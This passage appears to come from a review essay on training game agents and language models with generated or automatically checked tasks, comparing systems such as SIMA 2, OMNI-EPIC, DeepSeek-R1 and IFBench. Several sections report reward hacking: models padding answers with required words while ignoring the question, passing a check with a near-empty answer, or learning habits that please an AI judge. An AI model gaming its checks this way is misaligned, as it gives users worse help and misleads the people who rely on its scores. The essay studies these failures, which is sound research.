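Several later projects change one part of this recipe. *NitroGen* (2026) increases the variety of games much further, training an agent by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos from more than 1,000 games. A program worked out the players' actions from publicly available videos, so the researchers didn't need to commission demonstrations. On games it had never seen, the pretrained model's success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

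This is further evidence that experience of many games transfers to new ones, though the 52% is the best case, not an average. It also shows that demonstrations can be easy to collect when people have already published them for other reasons. *NitroGen* doesn't show the same for requests, because its agent doesn't take instructions in language. Gameplay videos show what players choose to do, but they rarely include a matching request for someone else to do it.

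*Game-TARS* (2025), which appeared shortly before SIMA 2, also trains an agent across a wide range of games. The agent follows human instructions and plays with a keyboard and mouse. Its pretraining included more than 20,000 hours of recorded game play, along with image captions, questions and computer-use data. The work supports adding game experience to a pretrained model, but as with SIMA 2, the training combines so many ingredients that it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

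*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presents SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's general game-playing agent. It also describes a research partnership that Google DeepMind announced earlier that year with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of people trade, form alliances and fight in one shared universe. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game. Moufarek and Bolton want agents there to remember and plan over weeks or months, far longer than the ten seconds SIMA's instructions took to carry out.

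In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four general-purpose coding agents played through programs rather than a keyboard and mouse. Their only objective was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. They divided the work among themselves and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Nobody demonstrated the game to them or intervened during the run.

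These agents acted by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that can read a character's surroundings and carry out commands such as walking somewhere, digging or crafting. SIMA 2 has to learn all of this from pixels and key presses. Gemini 4 Argon is also much newer than the models that scored 3.2% and 7.0%, so the results can't be compared directly. They do suggest that part of what SIMA 2 learned from human players was how to operate the controls, and that a good programming interface, which people have to build only once, can make demonstrations of the controls unnecessary.

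Defeating the dragon also suited a run without human feedback, because Minecraft's server log records the defeat, and Faldor and colleagues used that record to verify the win. The agents could fail hundreds of times and the goal would stay clear. If the task had been to mark a spot with a pile of rocks, Mineflayer would have helped the agents move the rocks, but the server log wouldn't have recorded whether the pile was useful as a marker.

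## Tracing human data that enters through pretrained language models

Training on new tasks can depend heavily on human data even when nobody labelled, demonstrated or judged anything for those tasks. This happens when a pretrained language model does work that people would otherwise do. The model can use what it learned from an enormous amount of human writing to invent tasks, decide whether an agent has succeeded or write the code for a simulated world. It can also become the agent itself. When SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, for example, one Gemini model set the tasks, another scored the attempts, and a third was the agent.

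Four questions help to find these entry points:

- Starting weights: had the agent, or any network inside it, learned from human data before this training began?
- Tasks: what proposes the tasks, or chooses which ones the agent practises?
- Success: what writes the check or gives the score?
- World: what built the world, and what describes it in words if a language model has to read about it?

In XLand (2021), ordinary programs did all of this work, and the agents began as untrained networks. People wrote those programs, but their choices amount to a few relations, objects and thresholds. A language model brings in far more information, including a great deal about what people want.

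### Goals suggested by a language model

An agent without a task can learn by earning rewards for doing something new, but most new things are useless to people. A household robot trained this way could rearrange the furniture forever. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) instead rewarded an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggested. They call the method ELLM, for "Exploring with LLMs".

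They tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a tree of achievements, in which making one thing often requires having made another. At each step a program describes the scene, listing for instance a tree, a cow and some water, and OpenAI's Codex model suggests things to do. A second program describes what the agent has just done. A pretrained text encoder E turns this description c and each suggested goal g_i into vectors, and the reward is

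r = max_i cos(E(c), E(g_i)) if this is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so an agent that chops a tree when "chop tree" is among the suggestions gets a reward of 1. The agent can be rewarded for each goal only once per episode. Without that limit, it kept repeating a few easy goals.

Du and colleagues also made the game harder by allowing 260 actions, most of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. ELLM unlocked about six achievements per episode. When they replaced the language model with a reward for any new action, sensible or not, the agent averaged fewer than three, and two standard novelty-seeking methods did no better. An agent given goals from the designers' list of sensible ones, with exact checks, unlocked nine. The language model therefore supplied much of the guidance that the designers could have written down.

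Some of that guidance also came from the researchers' prompt, whose examples of good suggestions included six of the ten sensible goals that earned the agent rewards. The result doesn't seem to depend on those examples, because performance held up with a prompt that contained only two example goals. But the second prompt told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft. People have written a huge amount about that game, so Crafter is a favourable test for a model trained on human text.

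With the second prompt, the share of suggestions that were sensible and possible fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, yet the agent learned about as well. Bad suggestions often do little harm because the agent can't carry them out and never earns a reward for them. Omissions can be more serious. The language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone, so the agent had no incentive to learn that step.

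In another experiment, Du and colleagues used Housekeep, a task close to the request "tidy up", in which a robot has to put away misplaced objects in a simulated room. Crowd workers had decided where each object belongs. The researchers asked InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, whether each object should go in each place. It rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong places, depending on the room, and accepted 50% to 88% of the right ones. In three of the four rooms, rewards based on its answers led to more correct placements during pretraining than novelty rewards did. The agent did best in the two rooms where InstructGPT was most accurate.

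This is good evidence that a language model can supply a widely shared standard without anybody labelling the robot's behaviour. Some of its "errors" are reasonable. For example, InstructGPT rated a vase on the living-room table as acceptable, while the crowd workers did not. But neither source shows where a particular family keeps its vase.

ELLM also needs accurate descriptions of what the agent does, which a program can produce only if it has access to the simulator's internal state. Du and colleagues tried replacing that program in Crafter with a network trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Performance fell but remained fairly good. One problem was that people described chopping grass by its result, a sapling, so the reward missed the goal "chop grass" every time. The researchers acknowledge that in some environments, training such a network could be less efficient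 than collecting demonstrations or programming the reward.

### Choosing what is worth learning

Clune called it a major open question how to limit a generator to environments that interest people. He later helped develop one answer, *OMNI*, in which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) ask a language model which tasks are interesting. They reason that people's writing is full of evidence about what interests or bores them.

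They combined this with a measure that needs no human text, called learning progress. It compares two running averages of the agent's success rate on a task, one recent and one slower to change:

progress = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|,

where f magnifies changes at low success rates. Tasks that the agent always fails or always completes score zero, so it practises them less. But learning progress can't tell that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting eight. OMNI therefore shows the language model what the agent can already do, asks which other tasks are interesting, and multiplies the sampling weight of each boring one by 0.001.

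In Crafter, the researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 that only repeated those in larger numbers and 1,023 the agent could never complete. They also tested OMNI both on 1,364 tasks in an extended version of BabyAI and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time, or more than 60% in the kitchen.

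| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The methods in the first three rows all had the same tasks available, so the size of the task space can't explain their differences. Learning progress alone achieved about two thirds of the total improvement in Crafter. The language model contributed less, but still substantially, and its contribution relative to learning progress was larger in the other two environments than in Crafter.

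Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model's choices with their own definition of interesting tasks, and the results hardly changed. The model had therefore reproduced a distinction that the researchers could make themselves. In Crafter the distinction was fairly easy, and a programmer could have written a rule to skip tasks that differ only in a number. The model also worked when the boring tasks were synonyms or combinations of other tasks, though each of these would have required another rule.

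The tasks people ask for may not be interesting. A player might ask a companion for ten pieces of wood several times a day, and much housework is boring but in constant demand. A proposer that looks for novelty could therefore move the generator's probabilities, g(x), away from the real request distribution, p(x). This did little damage in Crafter, where the agent also learned nearly 70 of the repetitive tasks, presumably because they needed the same skills as the interesting ones. It could matter more where a dull request needs a skill that the interesting tasks don't teach.

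The language model had a bigger role in the kitchen experiment, where GPT-4 invented the tasks and also wrote a check for each one, as a sequence of states that the objects must reach. For the task of slicing a potato with a knife, the check required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced. It did not require the agent to hold the knife. The simulator's rules may make this omission harmless, but it shows how a model can write a sensible instruction and a check that doesn't quite match it.

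The kitchen comparison is also harder to interpret than the Crafter one. The baselines drew random tasks that could require up to ten states in a row, and most of these were too hard. GPT-4 proposed tasks that were more meaningful but also easier, so some of the improvement from 2 to 13 may be due to difficulty alone. A baseline that drew only short random tasks would help separate the effect of meaningfulness from that of difficulty.

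Zhang and colleagues expect that a system trained to produce whatever a language model rates as interesting would eventually exploit the model's mistakes, making its ratings unreliable. They therefore propose to keep correcting the model with human evaluations of its choices, in addition to the human judgements it learned from text.

### Worlds written as code

OMNI can choose tasks only within somebody else's simulator. In a follow-up project, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds too. The process repeats these steps:

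1. A language model reads descriptions of some earlier tasks, including ones the agent failed, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes Python code for the world, the reward, the end of the episode and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A language model compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new.
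4. A simulated robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning. If it fails, the language model can change the world or the reward and let it try again.

The separate test of success is useful because a reward that helps a robot learn may not define the task well. When a robot is learning to run forward, for example, the reward can include its speed and the rhythm of its joints, while the test checks only how far it has gone. The robot never trains on the test, so it has less opportunity to exploit the test's errors.

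From three prewritten descriptions, the system produced tasks such as crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps and moving segments. In one run with training, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed six. Each task had its own specialist robot, so the experiments don't test whether practice on many generated worlds produces one agent that can handle new requests.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that couldn't see earlier tasks and another that dropped every request for interesting tasks. Both produced less varied tasks and made less progress, which shows that the archive of earlier tasks and the judgement of interest helped. But a language model still proposed and programmed every task in all three versions. They didn't test a version that drew its worlds from an ordinary procedural generator, which would be the most important ablation for judging how much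 human text contributed.

The measures also relied on pretrained models. One used a text encoder to place the tasks on a grid and counted the occupied squares. The other counted a solved task only if a language model rated it as interesting, which favours a system that already uses a language model to filter tasks by the same criterion.

In one part of the study, fifty participants judged success and agreed with the generated success tests 72.7% of the time. It's hard to say how much of the disagreement was due to bad code without knowing how often the participants agreed with one another. Faldor and colleagues had first tried models that judge images directly and found them less reliable than code.

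They can't rule out that the generated worlds resemble ones in the language model's training data. They searched online for copies and found none, and they argue that familiar worlds would still be useful. Both points are reasonable, but a world with new details can still draw on human ideas about what makes a good obstacle course.

### How SIMA 2 improved in a game it had never seen

By 2025, Google DeepMind was using a language model to judge videos. *SIMA 2* describes an agent that, after its main training on human play, improved by practising in the game ASKA without any human demonstrations from that game. In a repeating loop, one Gemini model observed the game and set tasks that seemed achievable from the current position, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored the recordings. The agent then trained on its scored attempts.

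The task setter set tasks for the agent, which participants had done in SIMA 2's main training. Developers could steer it through its prompt. It also received the agent's results, so it could set more tasks where the agent was weak.

The scoring model used a written rubric to give each recording a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covered whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done so without unnecessary actions. The team compared the model's scores with people's choices between pairs of recordings and adjusted the wording of the prompt until the two agreed well. This human feedback covered only a small set of recordings, but the adjusted prompt was then used to score every attempt.

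In the first experiment, a fixed set of tasks supplied by people replaced the task setter. The tasks included picking up sticks, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a workshop's menu. SIMA 2 initially scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed that mark on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

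But the same Gemini-based scoring was used both to train the agent and to produce the final result. The agent had also practised these tasks to raise its score under this rubric, which penalises detours, whereas the human players were just playing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would prefer the agent's performance to the experienced players'.

An imperfect judge can do the most harm when the agent is still weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge passes every real success but also 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge passes those 20 and 8 of the 80 failures, so 29% of the apparent successes are false. If the agent succeeds only five times, the judge passes 9.5 failures on average, and about two thirds of the apparent successes are false. Testing a judge on recordings of good players is therefore not enough to establish that it can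 train a beginner.

The second ASKA experiment used the full loop, with a task setter that focused on gathering resources, crafting, menus and building. SIMA 2 learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu, which it had struggled with before. To test the agent, the team had people instruct it step by step through the early stages of the game. It got much further than it had before the practice and built a shelter within an hour.

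This is the most convincing of the three results because the game, rather than Gemini's judgment, determines whether there is a shelter. The instructions also came from people instead of the task setter. But this was a demonstration in one game, and the people giving instructions did the planning.

In the last experiment, a model also generated the worlds. Genie 3 turns a text description or an image into a realistic scene that responds to a keyboard and mouse. The team had SIMA 2 practise in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the practised tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural scenes.

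The improvement in unfamiliar scenes suggests that the agent learned something general about finding its way to objects. But Gemini scored these attempts too, so the agent may have partly learned habits that raise Gemini's scores, such as stopping directly in front of something. Such habits would carry over from a shop to a forest just as well as a real skill would. An easy way to settle this would be to have people rate shuffled recordings from before and after the practice, without telling them which were which.

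### Letting a computer check the answer

A program can replace the language model as the judge. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), whose subtitle describes reasoning "with Zero Data", a language model invents programming puzzles for itself and a computer runs the code to check its answers. There are three kinds of puzzle. Suppose a program reverses a list, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 3]. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input and must predict the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In induction, it gets examples of inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program.

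To propose a new deduction or abduction task, the model looks at several earlier examples and writes a program and an input. The computer checks that the program runs, is safe and always gives the same result, and runs it to produce the output. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. People don't have to supply questions or answers, and the model helps create even the first examples.

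"Zero data" is accurate for these tasks, but the procedure starts from a pretrained model that could already write code because people had written a great deal of it. This is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so less human feedback enters this way than through InstructGPT. The rules for accepting a task also don't check whether anyone would want the program, so a useless puzzle can pass them, as it can pass XLand's difficulty filter.

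The Gemini 4 Argon agents that beat Minecraft in 2026 didn't need a language model to judge success either. But they started with what Gemini had learned from human text, which almost certainly included explanations of how to beat the game.

The table applies the four questions to all these systems. "New" means that the agent's own network started without pretraining.

| System | Starting weights | Tasks | Success | World |
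|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | New, with a pretrained text encoder | Codex or InstructGPT | Text encoder, comparing descriptions with goals | Built by people, described by a program |
| OMNI in Crafter and BabyAI | New | Listed by people, selected by GPT-3 or GPT-4 | Simulator's own check | Built by people |
| OMNI in AI2-THOR | New | GPT-4 | Code written by GPT-4 | Built by people |
| OMNI-EPIC | New | Language model | Code written by a language model | Code written by a language model for an existing simulator |
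| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Gemini, further trained on human play | People for the fixed set, Gemini for the full loop | Gemini | Built by people |
| SIMA 2 in Genie 3 | Gemini, further trained on human play | A set prepared in advance | Gemini | Genie 3 |
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained language model | The same model | Running the code | A programming language |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Minecraft | Gemini | People | Server log | Built by people |

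The experiments that replaced the language model with novelty, learning progress or random choice all used agents trained from scratch, so researchers could remove the language model and still have an agent to train. Removing pretraining from SIMA 2 or Absolute Zero would also remove most of the agent's abilities, which makes it much harder to tell what the generated tasks could achieve without human text.

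### Has human feedback been replaced, or was it collected earlier?

These results could be read as showing that human feedback has been replaced. No one showed SIMA 2 how to put out a campfire in ASKA, and no one labelled the robot's placements in Housekeep to train ELLM. People had already written the language models' training text for their own purposes, and the same model can propose tasks for a thousand games, so the human effort per task can become very small. For a developer deciding whether to hire annotators for the next game, that effort may be all that matters.

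The other reading is that the feedback was collected earlier and compressed. Ordinary writing contains requests (forum questions), demonstrations (recipes and game guides) and judgements (complaints and reviews). Companies also train assistant models using feedback they collected on purpose. When such a model proposes a task or scores an attempt, it applies a rough summary of what many people have said. If so, a generator that includes a language model isn't evidence that scripted diversity alone covers human requests.

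New human effort has fallen on both readings, but they differ on where the useful information comes from, and therefore on when it will run out. If it comes from earlier human data, the system should do well on things people often write about and badly on needs that are new, private or hard to put into words, such as how firmly a particular speaker likes her cup put down. If the human data has only provided a starting point, the system should be able to go well beyond it wherever there's a dependable check.

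The first reading looks right for judging success in programming, because running a program gives an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the supply of new puzzles has no obvious limit. The second fits the evidence better for choosing tasks and for standards such as "tidy". ELLM did best in the rooms where InstructGPT agreed most closely with the crowd, and in Crafter the language model could replace a distinction that researchers had drawn by hand. Neither result rules out some ability to go beyond the text, but both show that human knowledge contributed in identifiable ways.

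Training proposers on less human text would test this more directly. Du and colleagues found that smaller GPT-3 models gave worse results, but a model's size isn't the same as the amount of text it was trained on. A better test would be to train two models of the same size with the same computing budget, but remove everything about housework from one model's training text. If that model's output still showed that a vase doesn't belong in the sink, the judgment must have come from more general knowledge. A sharp drop in Housekeep performance would be evidence that the model had relied on people's recorded advice. Removing text about Minecraft would allow a similar test in Crafter.

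Researchers could replace Absolute Zero's proposer with a generator that combines programming commands at random, keep the same checks, and train one copy of the same pretrained model on each set of puzzles. If both copies improved equally, that would suggest that the human ideas in the proposer's puzzles hardly matter once a model has been pretrained, though both copies would still depend on that pretraining.

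Even knowing exactly where Gemini's information came from wouldn't show whether it is enough. Researchers could pause ASKA at several hundred points, ask players what they would want a companion to do next, and ask Gemini for proposals from the same points. They could then estimate how much of p(x) the proposals cover and whether the requests players make most often are also common among the proposals. If a few hundred proposals covered nearly everything the players wanted, collecting more requests would be a poor use of money, wherever Gemini's knowledge came from. If the proposals kept leaving out dull errands, running the task setter for longer would mostly produce more of the kinds of tasks it already proposes.

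## Language models: training on converted or checkable tasks against training on user requests

Developers of language models can see what people want from the requests users type into the product. Researchers can therefore train one model on tasks with automatic checks and another on real requests, then compare the two on held-out requests. Users rarely judge the results themselves, however. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on customers' prompts but hired raters to compare the answers. Most later studies rely on proxies, usually benchmarks based on users' queries with a language model as the judge.

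### Converted datasets against customers' prompts

By 2021, researchers had built many datasets with correct answers for narrow language tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) rewrote more than 60 of these datasets as instructions and trained FLAN, a model with 137 billion parameters, on the result. On kinds of task it hadn't trained on, and without worked examples, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) took the same approach with another model, T0, and found that including many different prompts helped.

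Templates produced the instructions, but people had written most of the texts and answers, so this was an easy way to reuse human data and only partly procedural generation. The tests were also benchmark datasets, so they had the same weakness as XLand's held-out games.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then tried both collections on real requests. They trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million FLAN examples and another on about a million from T0. They turned a third copy into InstructGPT in three steps:

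1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model practised on 31,000 prompts by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its answers.

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying earlier versions of it. The team split the prompts by customer, so no customer's requests appeared in both training and testing.

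Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, plus or minus 4 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues also ran a more informative comparison, of each model against the one from step 1, which had only imitated contractors' answers. InstructGPT won 73% of those comparisons, the FLAN model 30% and the T0 model 27%. Raters therefore preferred a model trained on about 13,000 prompts with human answers, and not yet on any rankings, to models trained on a million converted examples.

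Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, researchers design public datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they think it is difficult for such datasets to cover enough of the variety that interests users.

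A rough calculation shows how much the first reason could explain. If the FLAN model had tied with InstructGPT on the 18%, winning half of those comparisons, it would have needed to win about 16% of the rest to reach 22% overall. Its losses would then be concentrated in requests unlike its training tasks, as we would expect from the argument about goal languages.

InstructGPT had some advantages in this test, because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts and many of the raters had also produced its training data. But a separate group of raters, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT to ordinary GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The FLAN and T0 models also had some help from human judgement, because the team used the reward model to choose the best version of each. The raters could only guess what each customer had wanted.

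The result is several years old, and both kinds of training have changed since. FLAN and T0 learned by imitating the datasets' answers, many very short. Developers now often let a model write its own long answer and use a program to check the result, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models are also far more capable before this training starts than they were then.

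### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, measured how such training affects chat. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained model that had not been trained as an assistant and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without any demonstrations. It called the result R1-Zero. The reward gave equal weight to getting the task right, with a correct final answer or a program that passed its tests, and to putting the reasoning between the right markers.

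For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training compared them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If four of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness affects the reward, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so it must already succeed sometimes for training to work.

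On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also learned to check its own work and try other approaches without being taught to. This is strong evidence that automatic checks can greatly improve a pretrained model on problems with definite answers. But people had written many of the problems, including those from exams and programming contests. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was difficult to determine. As with SIMA 2's games, the need for a check limited which tasks the model could practise.

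R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering open questions. Its reward measured none of this. In later training, Guo and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable text. The check was easy to program once somebody had noticed the problem and decided that fixing it was worth the lower performance.

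The team trained the final model, R1, from the pretrained model rather than from R1-Zero, first having it imitate a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero had produced the original reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of it in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people then checked the results. The table shows the scores after this step and each later one. "Dev" marks the intermediate versions.

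| Model | Training at this stage | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Automatic checks only | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Imitation of readable solutions | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Automatic checks on reasoning problems, plus the language reward | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
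| R1 | Automatic checks and reward models for general requests | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are the benchmarks that approximate real use. Their instructions are based on users' queries, and a language model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4.

The reasoning training between Dev1 and Dev2 is the closest test here of whether checkable tasks help with ordinary requests. It raised the AIME score by 15 points, but AlpacaEval rose by only about 6 and ArenaHard fell by about 4. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training has limited influence on benchmarks of user preference. But the training covered only mathematics, programming, science and logic, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a much wider range of checkable tasks.

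The biggest improvements in chat came from the first imitation stage and the last stage, each of which added about 25 points on AlpacaEval. The last stage had 1,700 training steps and used general requests with preference rewards only in the final 400. The requests came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. The reward model for helpfulness had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model, so the improvement can't simply be credited to human preferences.

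Another reason for caution about the 92.3 on ArenaHard is that the team used ArenaHard's own prompt format to collect the judgements that trained R1's reward model. R1 may have learned to give better answers, but it may also have learned what a model prefers when it judges in that format. Guo and colleagues warn that longer training on these rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the reward's mistakes. They didn't use learned rewards for reasoning problems for the same reason.

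### Checkable instructions attached to real requests

Many requests include a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) studied whether training a model to meet some of these requirements helps it meet others. An older test, IFEval, had only 25 templates for such requirements, and small models were already scoring above 80% on it. The paper introduced a new test, IFBench, with 58 different requirements, such as writing twice as many statements as questions.

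IFBench adds these requirements to real prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Annotators checked that each of the 300 combinations made sense. The requirements reflect real use less closely than the prompts do. Some came from language-model users, but the researchers wrote the others, and they kept only requirements that a program could easily check.

For training, the team added requirements from IFEval and 29 new ones to other prompts, and rewarded the model only for meeting them. This raised the IFBench score of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on demonstrations and preferences, from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its score on requirements about particular words rose from 7% to 48%. None of IFBench's requirements appeared in training, so the model had learned something more general than the templates it was trained on.

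Variety helped here too. Training on prompts with five or six requirements worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. The researchers also varied the numbers in the templates, for example in "at most N sentences". Training on a wider range of numbers than the test's worked as well as or better than training on the same range, but training on a range that didn't overlap with the test's worked less well. This supports the view that generated diversity carries over to related tasks, and shows that its range matters.

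But the model became worse at answering the requests themselves. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, some highlighted text and several unrelated words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold many times and never mentioned flower prices.

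Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a reward model. If V is the reward for meeting the requirements and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less;
- V if V is 0 or less.

An answer with V = 1 therefore receives a reward of 2 if the reward model rates it favorably and 0.5 if it doesn't. The table shows how this changed the balance.

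| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on requirements only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on requirements and the reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model restored most of the lost quality but gave up more than three quarters of the improvement on IFBench.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet is unlikely to be a good summary. But in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the requirements don't explain all of the loss. They trained three small models, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of five settings. On average, the share of IFBench prompts whose requirements the models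 met rose from 27% to 45%, while answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. Even where a model met the requirements both before and after training, quality fell by 1.3 points. The requirements didn't force this drop, because the model's earlier answers had met them with higher quality.

Much larger models show similar behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for its answer to a request with no added requirement. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". That passes the check, but the judges gave it 2.00.

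Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. If x is the request, c the requirement and y the answer, the most probable answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures how well the answer meets the requirement, and the second measures how likely the answer would be if the user had made the request without the requirement. The automatic check rewards only the first term.

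In their remedy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning writes one answer to the request with the requirement and one to the request without it. The researchers then calculate how likely this model is to give each answer to the plain request, and use the two likelihoods as a lower and an upper limit. A new answer that meets at least one requirement gets a small bonus if its likelihood lies between the limits, and no reward at all if it lies above the upper one. When the researchers tried rewarding likelihood without limits, the smallest model wrote long, repetitive answers, and their quality fell by half.

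With both limits, the models met the requirements of 35% of the prompts, a smaller gain than the rise from 27% to 45%, but the quality of their answers stayed at about 4.6. Nobody had to judge answers for this method because the older model supplied the standard, drawing on human text and its earlier training as an assistant. A language model judged the quality, so people might see a smaller or larger difference.

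### Writing a checklist for each request

Researchers can also have a language model work out what a request itself requires, instead of attaching checkable requirements to it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does this for 130,000 requests from WildChat. For each request, small models write answers of varying quality, and a larger model lists the ways an answer could fail. The list becomes a set of weighted yes-or-no questions.

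The larger model then scores answers on every question. If it is confident that a program can check a question exactly, such as how many times a letter appears, it also writes the program, and the score for that question is the average of the model's score and the program's result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer the answers with higher total scores.

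The trained model improved on all five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The other automatic methods in the comparison all gave mixed results. One of them, which used the leading reward model Skywork, did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval but made the model worse at meeting explicit requirements, so neither kind of judge is better for every request. On IFEval's strictest measure, the score fell from 72.5% to 68.0% with Skywork and stayed about the same, at 72.6%, with checklists.

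At first, the model also sometimes satisfied many checklist items by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added an item to every checklist on whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone. People had to notice the problem, but their one-sentence fix applied to all 130,000 requests.

The checklist results suggest that, for text, human requests and automatic rewards work well together if a language model can judge the parts that a program can't. *VerIF* (2025) measured the effects of the language model's judgement and the programs' checks separately, although on benchmark instructions instead of logged requests. On IFEval, which consists of exact requirements, removing either one lowered the score by 8 to 10 points. On CFBench, a test of complex instructions with a wider mix of requirements, the score fell from 72%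 to 59% without the language model's judgement, but was 73% without the programs.

### Synthetic tasks for agents that use tools

Language models increasingly act as agents, calling other software to search records, send messages or change bookings. Developers generate large numbers of practice tasks for them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tested whether this practice transfers. A model that had already learned from demonstrations was given reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone, and it improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A version trained by reinforcement learning only on programming and search did not improve on them.

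The tasks were hard enough to be useful. An experimental DeepSeek model solved only 12% of a sample, and the best closed models solved at most 62%. The comparison also suggests that the kind of training task matters, since training on checkable programming and search tasks didn't carry over to other tools. This result is more favorable to generated tasks than R1's chat scores, but designers wrote the benchmark tasks. In Tau2Bench, for example, a language model plays the customer and follows a prepared description of what the customer wants, while real customers might want something else or change their minds.

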